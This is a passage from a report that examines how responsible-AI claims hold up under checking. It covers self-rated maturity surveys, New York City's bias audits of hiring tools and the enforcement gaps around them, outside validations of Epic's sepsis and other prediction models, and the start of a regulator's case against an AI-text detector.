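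Suppose Larkfield has implemented 15 of the 45 practices and plans another 10, spread evenly across the dimensions. It gets 40 of the 90 available points, for a score of 44. Its manager rates the company 6 out of 10. That rating is far too high if the manager means that Larkfield has done 60% of the practices, but it may be accurate if the manager means that Larkfield is a little better than its competitors. The manager may also think that some of the 45 practices don't apply to Larkfield's software, in which case 6 could even be too low.

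Fifth Quadrant's earlier results show how uncertain the conversion is. In 2024, the mean score was also 44, but respondents rated their capability at 7.4, and Fifth Quadrant saw "misplaced optimism" among the less mature groups. In 2025, the average rating was again 7.4, with a mean score of 43. These ratings would look inflated if 5.9 were accurate for organisations that score 44, but we have no independent reason to think it is. The questions also differed. Survey respondents rated their capability to design and build a responsible AI system, whereas users of the tool rated their ability to use AI responsibly, so a manager who buys all the company's AI could sensibly give different answers.

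The self-ratings contain some information, since they rise from each band to the next, but they rise very little. Between the Emerging and Leading bands, the average score goes from 16 to 81, while the average self-rating goes from 6.5 to 8.0. Multiplying the self-ratings by ten makes the Emerging organisations appear to overrate themselves by 49 points and the Leading ones to underrate themselves by one. Perhaps organisations that have done little have an inflated view of themselves, or perhaps most people avoid the bottom half of a ten-point scale, whatever they are rating.

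A better test would ask for both answers in the same unit. Before showing the list, Fifth Quadrant could describe the kinds of practice it covers and ask respondents how many of the 45 they expect to have implemented. A manager who guesses 30 and then ticks 15 has overestimated. The 15 would still be self-reported, but the test would show whether the two answers agree.

### Surveys of large companies

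Organisations outside Australia also report more governance than control. For *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (2025), Reuel, Connolly and colleagues surveyed senior executives at 1,000 companies around the world in February and March 2024. They excluded companies with annual revenue below $499 million and executives who had no knowledge of decisions about responsible AI.

The survey produced two scores for each company. Organisational maturity covers governance, risk management, training and support from leaders. Operational maturity covers measures applied to the AI systems themselves, such as reducing bias or defending against attacks. Reuel and colleagues placed both scores on the same five-stage scale: Initial, Assessing, Determined, Managed and Optimized.

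On organisational maturity, 63% of companies were at the Managed stage and 9% were at Optimized, the top stage. On operational maturity, 6% were Managed and 0.8% were Optimized. No company was Optimized on both. Reuel and colleagues conclude that companies may appear better prepared to handle AI responsibly than they are.

That conclusion is plausible, but the scoring exaggerates the difference. For organisational maturity, each answer earned 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 points, so companies got credit for partial progress. For operational maturity, a measure earned 100 points if it was fully in operation and nothing otherwise. A company halfway through everything could score 50 on organisational maturity and 0 on operational maturity. The two scores therefore aren't comparable, even though both run from 0 to 100 and use the same stage names.

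The operational score also depends on which risks executives identified as relevant to their company, because they answered questions only about measures for those risks. Only 29% selected fairness and non-discrimination, and a company that didn't select it could ignore bias without losing points. Companies that identified more risks tended to have lower operational scores. Reuel and colleagues suggest that greater exposure to risk makes mitigation harder, but a company that overlooks a risk is also scored on fewer measures.

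When asked about generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, 88% of the executives said that the developers of the underlying models, rather than the organisations using them, should deal with the risks.

An older survey by the consulting firm BCG compared self-ratings with reported practices more directly. *Are You Overestimating Your Responsible AI Maturity?* (2021) covered 1,034 organisations with at least 2,000 employees and $500 million in revenue. Managers or executives who worked directly with AI described their organisation's responsible AI programme as fully implemented (35%), partially implemented (52%), limited to defining principles (11%) or not begun (2%). They also answered 21 questions about what the organisation had done.

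BCG used cluster analysis, a statistical method that groups similar sets of answers, to sort the organisations into four stages: leading (21%), advanced (31%), developing (34%) and lagging (14%). It then compared each organisation's stage with its self-description and found that 55% were less advanced than they believed. Among those that claimed full implementation, 54% had overestimated their progress.

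BCG doesn't explain how it matched the four descriptions to the four stages. It would be natural to pair "fully implemented" with "leading" and "partially implemented" with "advanced", but a manager who chose "partially implemented" might have meant what BCG calls "developing". BCG would then count an accurate answer as an overestimate. The boundaries between stages also came from cluster analysis, so they depended on the answers of the organisations in the sample, and respondents could not have known them in advance. The 55% is therefore a weak estimate of how many organisations overrated themselves, and it is several years old.

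BCG has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells advice on AI and a company that learns it is behind may want to buy some. The same concern applies, to varying degrees, to the other surveys. Fifth Quadrant's 2026 results end with an invitation to see how the company helps organisations improve. Accenture, another consulting firm, helped pay for the global survey and employs four of its seven authors, though Reuel and colleagues publish their scoring rules and discuss likely biases.

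The problem extends to maturity models in general. *Piloting a Maturity Model for Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (Ferreira, Grilo and Maia, 2025) cites a 2021 review by Schuster and colleagues that found 15 approaches to assessing companies' AI maturity. The reviewers excluded 12 because they lacked documentation or an empirical basis and could be seen as offers of consulting.

None of these surveys included an audit of the practices that organisations reported, and the errors could go in either direction. A respondent might tick "implemented" for a bias review that one team tried once, which would make the gap between confidence and practice wider than reported. But a chief information officer with 15 minutes to complete a survey may not know about every test that the engineers run, which would make the gap look too wide. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that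 the standardised data needed to track fairness, privacy and explainability over time does not exist. Fifth Quadrant could learn a good deal by sending auditors to check the reported practices of even 30 of its respondents.

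## New York City's required bias audits of hiring tools

New York City began enforcing *Local Law 144* (New York City Council, 2021) in July 2023. The law requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an outside auditor test each tool for bias every year, and to publish a summary of the results. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Outsiders can compare the published results with what employers and software companies claim. This evidence comes almost entirely from public documents, and the researchers who collected it did not test the tools themselves.

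### Which tools count, and who decides

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to produce a "simplified output", such as a score or recommendation, and that substantially helps an employer screen people for a job or promotion. It doesn't cover spreadsheets or junk-mail filters. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, defined "substantially" in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). A tool meets the definition if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those reached by people.

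Whether the law applies therefore depends on how each employer uses the tool. Suppose two companies in the city use Larkfield's ranking software to help decide whom to interview. One gives the software's score 40% of the weight, and gives experience and a written test 30% each. The other gives the score 30% and the other two criteria 35% each. The first company needs an audit, but the second needs one only if it lets the score overrule the other criteria.

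Each employer makes this judgement about itself. It doesn't have to register its tools with the city, and Wright and colleagues found no formal way for anyone else to challenge its decision.

Larkfield, as the developer, isn't required to get an audit. DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), assigns that responsibility to the employer or employment agency, although a developer may arrange an independent audit of its own product. The law applies to early screening as well as final decisions. It doesn't apply when an employer searches a CV database for people to invite to apply, because those people haven't yet applied for a specific job.

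### What the auditor calculates

The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool. The auditor also can't work for the employer or the developer, or have a financial interest in either, though one of them usually pays for the audit. DCWP doesn't approve auditors or keep a list of them.

At a minimum, the auditor works out two figures for each group of applicants. The selection rate is the share of the group that the tool selects to move forward. The impact ratio is the group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most-selected group. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool selects 50 of the men and 42 of the women:

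- Selection rate for men: 50 ÷ 100 = 50%
- Selection rate for women: 42 ÷ 100 = 42%
- Impact ratio for women: 42% ÷ 50% = 0.84

The auditor does this for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, such as Black women. DCWP's sample audits have two sexes and seven racial or ethnic groups, which produce 14 combinations and 23 ratios in all. The auditor may leave out the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must explain why and still report the group's numbers. The law doesn't require figures on age, disability or pregnancy.

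Some tools score applicants and leave the selection to the employer. For these tools, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the scoring rate, which is the share of each group that scores above the median score.

The figures should normally come from historical data, which are records of real applicants the tool has assessed. An auditor may pool records from several employers, and an employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. If there are too few records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data, which the rules define as any data that isn't historical. DCWP sets no standard for producing test data and no threshold for statistical significance, but it forbids auditors from inferring applicants' sex or race when the records don't include them.

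Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit in the employment section of its website. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, each group's numbers, rates and ratios, and how many applicants the auditor couldn't place in a group. The employer must also post the date it began using the tool, and give applicants who live in the city at least 10 business days' notice. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process if one is available, but the rules don't require the employer to provide one.

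### A result without a pass mark

In the United States, the usual test of whether an impact ratio is too low is the four-fifths rule, from federal guidelines of 1978. Federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, which means an impact ratio below 0.8. The 0.84 in the example would be acceptable under this rule. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces many federal laws against discrimination at work, has called it "merely a rule of thumb". Whether a ratio is above or below 0.8 doesn't settle whether there was illegal discrimination.

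Local Law 144 doesn't adopt the four-fifths rule or any other threshold. DCWP tells employers that the law requires no specific action, whatever the audit results. DCWP's rules include a sample audit of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". In it, 75% of Hispanic men and 25% of Asian women score above the median, so the impact ratio for Asian women is 0.33. The sample has only 16 Hispanic men and 12 Asian women, but an employer that got the same ratio from thousands of applicants could publish it and keep using the tool without breaking this law.

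Local Law 144 penalizes using a tool without an audit, a published summary or the required notices. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. Other laws against discrimination still apply, and DCWP passes complaints about discrimination to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

The "bias audit" is therefore closer to an independent evaluation that the employer has to publish. It is not quite an audit in the sense used so far, because the auditor has no set requirement to check the figures against.

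A tool can also have a serious problem even if its impact ratio is above 0.8. Larkfield's software failed its second team's test because it rejected too many qualified women. In that test it selected 420 of the 1,000 men and 360 of the 1,000 women, which gives an impact ratio of 0.86. That would satisfy the four-fifths rule, but the ratio doesn't measure how many qualified women were rejected.

The federal rule may not last. In June 2026 the US Justice Department announced its opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact (unequal outcomes, whatever the employer intended) are unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. The law firm Ogletree Deakins reported in July that the EEOC planned to rescind interpretive parts of the 1978 guidelines and expected to take final action in November. The EEOC (2026) has also proposed ending the workforce reports that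 Local Law 144 uses for its categories of sex, race and ethnicity. Employers could still calculate the city's ratios, which don't depend on the 0.8 threshold, but the city might have to define the categories itself.

### How missing data can reverse a result

Applicants often decline to state their sex or race. The auditor must report how many do so, but leaves them out of the ratios.

Suppose the tool in the earlier example also assessed 40 applicants whose sex nobody recorded, and selected none of them. The published ratio would still be 0.84. The table shows what the ratio would have been if the auditor had known the sex of those 40 applicants. All the numbers are invented.

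| The 40 unrecorded applicants | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as the rules require | 50 of 100 (50%) | 42 of 100 (42%) | 0.84 for women |
| 20 men and 20 women | 50 of 120 (42%) | 42 of 120 (35%) | 0.84 for women |
| 15 men and 25 women | 50 of 115 (43%) | 42 of 125 (34%) | 0.77 for women |
| All women | 50 of 100 (50%) | 42 of 140 (30%) | 0.60 for women |
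| All men | 50 of 140 (36%) | 42 of 100 (42%) | 0.85 for men |

If 23 or more of the 40 were women, the ratio would be below 0.8. The tool made the same decisions in every row, so a reader who sees only the 0.84 can't tell whether the tool meets the four-fifths rule.

### What 116 audits contained

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The city keeps no public collection, so the search took the six researchers hundreds of hours. They checked employers' careers pages, job descriptions and privacy policies, used search engines, and compared their list with other researchers' lists. An audit on an auditor's website sometimes led them to several more. Some employers and auditors replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, so the researchers began saving permanent copies.

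The researchers found 44 reports posted by 31 organisations. The reports contained 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of job. The researchers found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Much of that software may fall outside the law, and the researchers probably missed some audits. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which has brought complaints about discriminatory hiring tools, but the team published its data and code so that others can check the counts.

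In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, and none by sex alone. When the researchers grouped the results by type of comparison, 23% of the sets included a ratio below 0.8. In 41% of those sets, the tool favoured a White group over a non-White group by more than the four-fifths rule allows, and the rest showed no clear pattern.

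It is hard to tell from these ratios how the tools affect real applicants. Of the 44 reports, 75% used historical data and 16% used test data, while the source was unclear for the other 9%. Some auditors who used test data generated applicants' scores at random. Random scores put about half of every group above the median, so the ratios are close to 1.00 regardless of how the tool scores real people. In another audit, the test data gave every group the same selection rate.

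Pooling historical data from several employers can also hide bias. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women at one employer, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.50. The auditor adds records from other employers, where the tool selected 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women. The pooled ratio is 0.95, and the first employer can publish that figure. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of the data in an employer's audit was its own. They found identical results in reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue, all audited by DCI Consulting Group. They couldn't establish why the results matched, but pooling, which the law allows, may explain it.

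Using the median creates another problem for tools that only give scores, because employers choose their own cutoffs. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the audit reports a ratio of 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, the women's selection rate is a third of the men's, and the published audit would not show this.

The most common difficulty was missing data. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and in several audits the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could move each ratio. For each group, they assumed that all the applicants with missing data belonged to it, and worked out two extremes:

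- Lowest selection rate: known selected ÷ (known applicants + missing)
- Highest selection rate: (known selected + missing) ÷ (known applicants + missing)

They then divided both by the selection rate of the most-selected group. For the women in the invented example, the lowest rate is 42 ÷ 140, or 30%, and the highest is 82 ÷ 140, or 59%. Dividing by the men's 50% gives a range from 0.60 to 1.17. (The upper figure assumes that the tool selected all 40, which the researchers allowed for because the summaries may not say.)

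On this calculation, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. But it makes the extreme assumption that the worst case holds for every ratio at once, which is impossible because the same missing applicants can't all be both Black women and Asian men. When the researchers assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. They doubt that assumption too, since earlier research suggests that people who withhold this information differ from those who give it. Neither percentage is an estimate of how many tools are biased, but both are high enough that a published ratio above 0.8 is weak reassurance when it leaves out many applicants.

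Many audits also broke the rules or applied them in unusual ways. Employers have to publish the date they first used the tool, but the researchers couldn't find it for 86% of the audits. In 54%, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate, as the rules require. The researchers found 2024 follow-ups to only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although some of the other employers may have stopped using the tool.

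Companies still made strong claims about their audits. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". The public version of that audit didn't appear to give the number of applicants in each group or say whether any data were missing. A dashboard for another tool, based entirely on test data, showed every result in green. One auditor said tools had "passed" even though it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool in any respect. Ratios for only some applicants can't show that a tool is free of bias.

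### Why a missing audit does not prove a violation

Most employers in the city have not published an audit that the public can find. Wright and colleagues tried to measure this in autumn 2023, a few months after enforcement began. They trained 155 Cornell University students to search employers' websites as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The sample of 391 employers came mainly from those that had hired recent Cornell graduates, so it leans towards professional jobs.

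The team found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 (about 5%) had posted a report. The students often gave up after clicking through nearly 20 pages. Documents that looked like audits often turned out to be diversity statements, privacy notices or something else.

Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for finding nothing, and only some of them involve a violation, so the results don't show that about 95% of employers were breaking the law.

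| Possible reason | Would the employer be breaking the law? |
|---|---|
| It doesn't use an automated hiring tool | No |
| It uses a covered tool but doesn't know about the law | Yes |
| It has decided that its tool falls outside the law | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit but keeps it private | Yes, if it is using the tool |
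| It sends its notices by email or post | No, but it must still publish the audit |
| It has posted the documents where people can't easily find them | Possibly, since the rules require a "clear and conspicuous" place |

Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that have complied but not those that haven't, because they don't know which employers the law covers. When the team wrote to employers, 26 replied, and 23 said that the law didn't apply to them. One said that it used such tools elsewhere but avoided using them for jobs in New York in order to comply. If other employers did the same, the law has had an effect that counting published audits wouldn't detect. Another employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law didn't cover its tool.

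The audits that employers publish may also be the more favorable ones. Of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected, nine (2.3%) were below 0.8. The 53% in the later study is the share of audits with at least one ratio that low, and an audit can have 23 ratios. If each ratio had a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, independently of the others, about 42% of audits with 23 ratios would contain at least one. Real ratios aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide, but the two studies' results are closer than they look.

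Still, nine low ratios are fewer than auditors would have expected. In interviews for a companion study by Groves and colleagues, people in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Employers could have a financial reason to withhold an audit, since Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, while a published ratio below 0.8 could become evidence in a discrimination case that costs far more. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 before their study began, although it may simply have stopped using the tool. If employers often withhold bad results, the published audits make hiring tools look fairer than they are, and outsiders can't measure the difference.

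### The Comptroller's check on the city

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local government, published a report on how DCWP had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026), the Comptroller's staff concluded that DCWP had no effective system for enforcing the law. Timko and Schmidt give a fuller account in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which conducted the audits in about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected and stands to gain if employers expect stricter enforcement.

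DCWP had reviewed 32 companies that researchers at Cornell and the ACLU had identified as publishing bias audits, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and whether companies had posted what they should. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) adds that DCWP hadn't followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which was available to help.

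This is a better comparison than most, since both sets of reviewers looked at the same companies and applied the same law. It suggests that DCWP's review missed a good deal. But one company may account for several of the 17 potential violations, and some may not be violations. The sample also included only companies that had published something, so it can't show how many others should have published an audit and didn't.

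DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find those companies, and it received very few. The Comptroller's staff tested the process by calling 311, the city's information line, with complaints about hiring tools. Operators misdirected 75% of the calls and told one caller to complain to the employer. Applicants can also hardly complain about a tool they don't know an employer has used. The small number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers are complying.

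DCWP replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources justified relying on complaints. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, closer review of bias audits, checks that employers renew them every year, and more use of the technology office. But it declined to research why complaints were so rare, to investigate fully the potential violations that the Comptroller's staff had found, or to set up a process for finding violations that no one had complained about. Without such a process, DCWP can't know whether violations are rare.

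DCWP has since become more assertive under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, reports a larger budget, more staff and a new division for research and analytics. It advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools, though most of the initiatives it describes concern pricing, subscriptions and customer service. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, published in October, reports that Levine's plans for AI emphasise enforcing existing laws. Stricter enforcement of Local Law 144 could produce more and better audits, but the law would still let employers keep using a tool with a poor result. New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) requires a study of how automated employment decision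 tools and other algorithms affect employees, which could provide some of the evidence on outcomes that the audits lack.

The city also relies on self-reporting for the AI that its own agencies use. A separate audit in 2023 examined how agencies including the police and the education department governed AI, and the Comptroller's office published a follow-up in August 2026. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that the city had only partly carried out the 2023 recommendations by April. It had issued preliminary guidance and begun assessing risks, but some assessments were voluntary, and the city still depended on agencies to report their own tools and had no complete inventory. The city's technology office replied that its latest annual report documented a record number of tools. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which was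 due by June, is supposed to assess agencies' tools and take complaints from the public. In July, City Hall said that the budget included six positions for the office.

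## Product claims retested by hospitals and regulators

New York's bias audits measure how often a hiring tool selects people from each group, but not whether it selects the right people. Hospitals can check whether the software they buy predicts correctly, because they later learn what happened to each patient. Several have compared the accuracy they measured with the accuracy the developer reported. In ISO/IEC's terms, these checks are second-party assessments because the hospitals are customers, but the developer doesn't control them.

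### What Epic reported and what Michigan measured

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals has it. Early treatment saves lives, but the condition is hard to recognise as it develops. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records to many US hospitals, released a model that checks those records for signs of sepsis. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and staff get an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen. By 2021, 170 Epic customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, were using it.

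Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and a model that ranks patients at random has an AUC of 0.5.

Suppose two patients with sepsis score 9 and 4, and three without it score 7, 3 and 2. There are six ways to pair a patient with sepsis and one without. The patient with sepsis scores higher in five of them (the exception is 4 against 7), so the AUC is 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83. This doesn't mean the model diagnoses 83% of patients correctly. A hospital also can't predict the number of alerts from the AUC alone, because that number depends on the threshold.

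In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital system between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The model's AUC was 0.63. The hospital used an alert threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range. The table shows the results at that threshold, with some counts calculated from the published totals.

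| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, although it produced alerts for 18% of all hospital stays. Only 12% of those alerts were correct, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Doctors had already given timely antibiotics in most of the cases the model caught. It identified 183 patients who hadn't received them in time, or 7% of everyone with sepsis.

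Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the findings. The company argued that the researchers had ignored the tuning hospitals need to do before using the model. It also said that a threshold of 6 was low and would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while a higher threshold would give doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. It added that the model might have helped the 183 patients.

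Epic was right that a higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would then have missed at least as many sepsis cases, and probably more. The choice of threshold also can't explain the low AUC, because the AUC is calculated by comparing patients' scores without a threshold.

### Version 2 and Epic's other tools

The Michigan results concern version 1 of Epic's model. Version 2, which Epic released in 2022, uses a different statistical method, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients' records. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, and more than 100 organisations were still using version 1.

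Epic's figure for version 2 was much closer to the results of later testing. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated version 2 on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with Epic's reported range of 0.83 to 0.86. Version 2 also outperformed version 1 at every site, including the University of Michigan.

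This result warrants some caution. All four health systems had retrained the model, so the study doesn't show how well it works without retraining. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour of care if the patient's blood count wasn't yet available, which excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. Staff were also using the alerts. If an alert prompted a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, the patient became more likely to meet the study's definition of sepsis, which could make the model look more accurate than it was. The researchers think this effect was limited, because recorded sepsis rates didn't change after the hospitals switched versions.

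Despite a good AUC, the model still raised many false alarms. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients the model flagged had sepsis. The study wasn't designed to show whether the alerts saved lives.

Outsiders cannot easily find out what Epic claims, because the company makes written descriptions of its models available to customers but not to the public. Wong, Currey and colleagues learned the range of 0.83 to 0.86 from two Epic employees in a Microsoft Teams meeting. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, give the company's figure as 0.84 to 0.88.

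The sepsis model is one of several prediction tools that Epic sells. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined the results of 22 outside studies of these tools, published between 2018 and August 2025.

| What the tool predicts | AUC reported by Epic | Combined AUC in outside studies | Outside studies |
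|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis (version 1) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 3 |
| Sudden deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 | 7 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 5 |
| Death (end-of-life care index) | 0.89 | 0.76 | 3 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 2 |

All five outside figures are lower than Epic's, though the one for the deterioration tool is very close. Some of the larger gaps partly reflect which patients the researchers chose. Two of the three studies of the end-of-life index included only people with cancer and found AUCs of 0.73 and 0.71. The third covered 215,731 people aged 65 or over and found 0.82, much closer to Epic's 0.89.

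The sepsis results also vary more than the combined figure suggests. Nine of the 11 sites in that figure come from a single study. Wong, Currey and colleagues later measured version 1 at their four health systems and found AUCs from 0.65 to 0.84, so it did reach Epic's range at some of them.

### How a figure can be right in one hospital and wrong in another

Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that the two sides had defined sepsis differently and that Epic's analysis was not wrong. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

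Dutta and colleagues measured how much the definition of sepsis can affect a model's AUC. They ran version 2 of Epic's sepsis model on 198,494 visits in 2024 at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in Massachusetts, without showing the scores to staff. They then applied three standard definitions of sepsis to the same visits. The AUC was 0.85 under the CDC's surveillance definition, 0.89 under the definition Epic used to train the model, and 0.94 under one based on Medicare's quality measure. The number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, depending on the definition. A developer could therefore truthfully report any of the three AUCs, and a hospital that used another definition could get a noticeably different result.

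The timing of the predictions matters even more, because a doctor who suspects sepsis may order antibiotics and a blood culture hours before the patient meets the formal criteria. Version 1 of the model used antibiotics as a predictor, so its score could rise because the doctor already suspected sepsis. The prediction would be correct, but the doctor would learn nothing new from it. Researchers call this label leakage because the model's input data contains information about the outcome it is supposed to predict.

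Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, using 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan. They kept the model, patients and threshold the same and changed only which predictions they counted.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All predictions until the patient left hospital | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
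| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The first AUC is above the range that Epic reported for version 1, and the last is slightly below 0.5, the score expected from random guessing. In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria, so they already suspected sepsis in most of the patients whom the model could flag early by the formal definition. Part of the drop in AUC may occur because the model has less information early in a hospital stay. But hospitals buy the model to identify patients whose sepsis doctors haven't noticed, and the last row comes closest to measuring how well it does this.

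Version 2 seems to depend less on what doctors have already done. When Wong, Currey and colleagues counted only predictions made before doctors had ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test often used to check for sepsis), the AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta and colleagues also conclude that performance didn't fall significantly before doctors recognised sepsis. However, under the definition used to train the model, the AUC in their study fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before the first lactate test.

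A model can also do worse because the patients are different. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of version 1 of the model at nine hospitals, with more than 800,000 patient encounters. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, perhaps because sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in people who are already very ill. Patel and colleagues report AUCs from 0.54 to 0.72 across the nine hospitals.

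A model that ranks patients equally well at every hospital would still produce a larger share of false alarms where sepsis is rarer. Suppose it catches 60% of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 10% of other patients. If 70 of every 1,000 patients develop sepsis, it flags 42 patients with sepsis and 93 without, so 31% of its alerts are correct. If only 20 of every 1,000 develop sepsis, it flags 12 with sepsis and 98 without, so 11% of its alerts are correct.

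Hospitals can't simply copy another hospital's threshold. To catch 60% of sepsis cases with version 2, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare, in Georgia, needed 37. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have had fewer false alarms but missed many more cases.

Researchers can also measure accuracy per patient or per prediction. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) did both for version 2 at three hospitals near Boston that hadn't retrained it. The per-patient analysis used each patient's highest score, but for patients who developed sepsis, it included only scores from the eight hours before onset. The AUC was 0.86, with about six false alerts for every true one. The per-prediction analysis checked every hour whether a recent high score was followed by sepsis within eight hours. The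 AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

The per-patient method ignores earlier false alarms for people who later develop sepsis, so it can make the model look better than it does to the staff who receive the alerts. The 0.62 figure for version 2 remains unsettled, because Dutta and colleagues found a per-prediction AUC of 0.84 over the same eight-hour horizon, using a retrained model and a different way of combining predictions.

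### Claims that regulators challenged

Regulators have brought cases against companies in other fields whose accuracy claims seemed too good. Neither these cases nor the hospital studies show what share of AI companies' claims are false. Regulators look for claims that seem suspicious, and researchers choose which tools to test and may be drawn to popular or doubtful ones. Patel and colleagues also warn of a bias in the other direction, because studies with poor results may be less likely to be published.

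The three companies below all settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The evidence against them also varied a good deal.

According to the Federal Register (2025), Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and claimed it was over 98% accurate across all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive advertising, filed a complaint in April 2025, citing independent testing in which the tool was right 53% of the time on general-purpose content. Workado had said it developed the tool with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the underlying model had been prepared only to classify academic writing.

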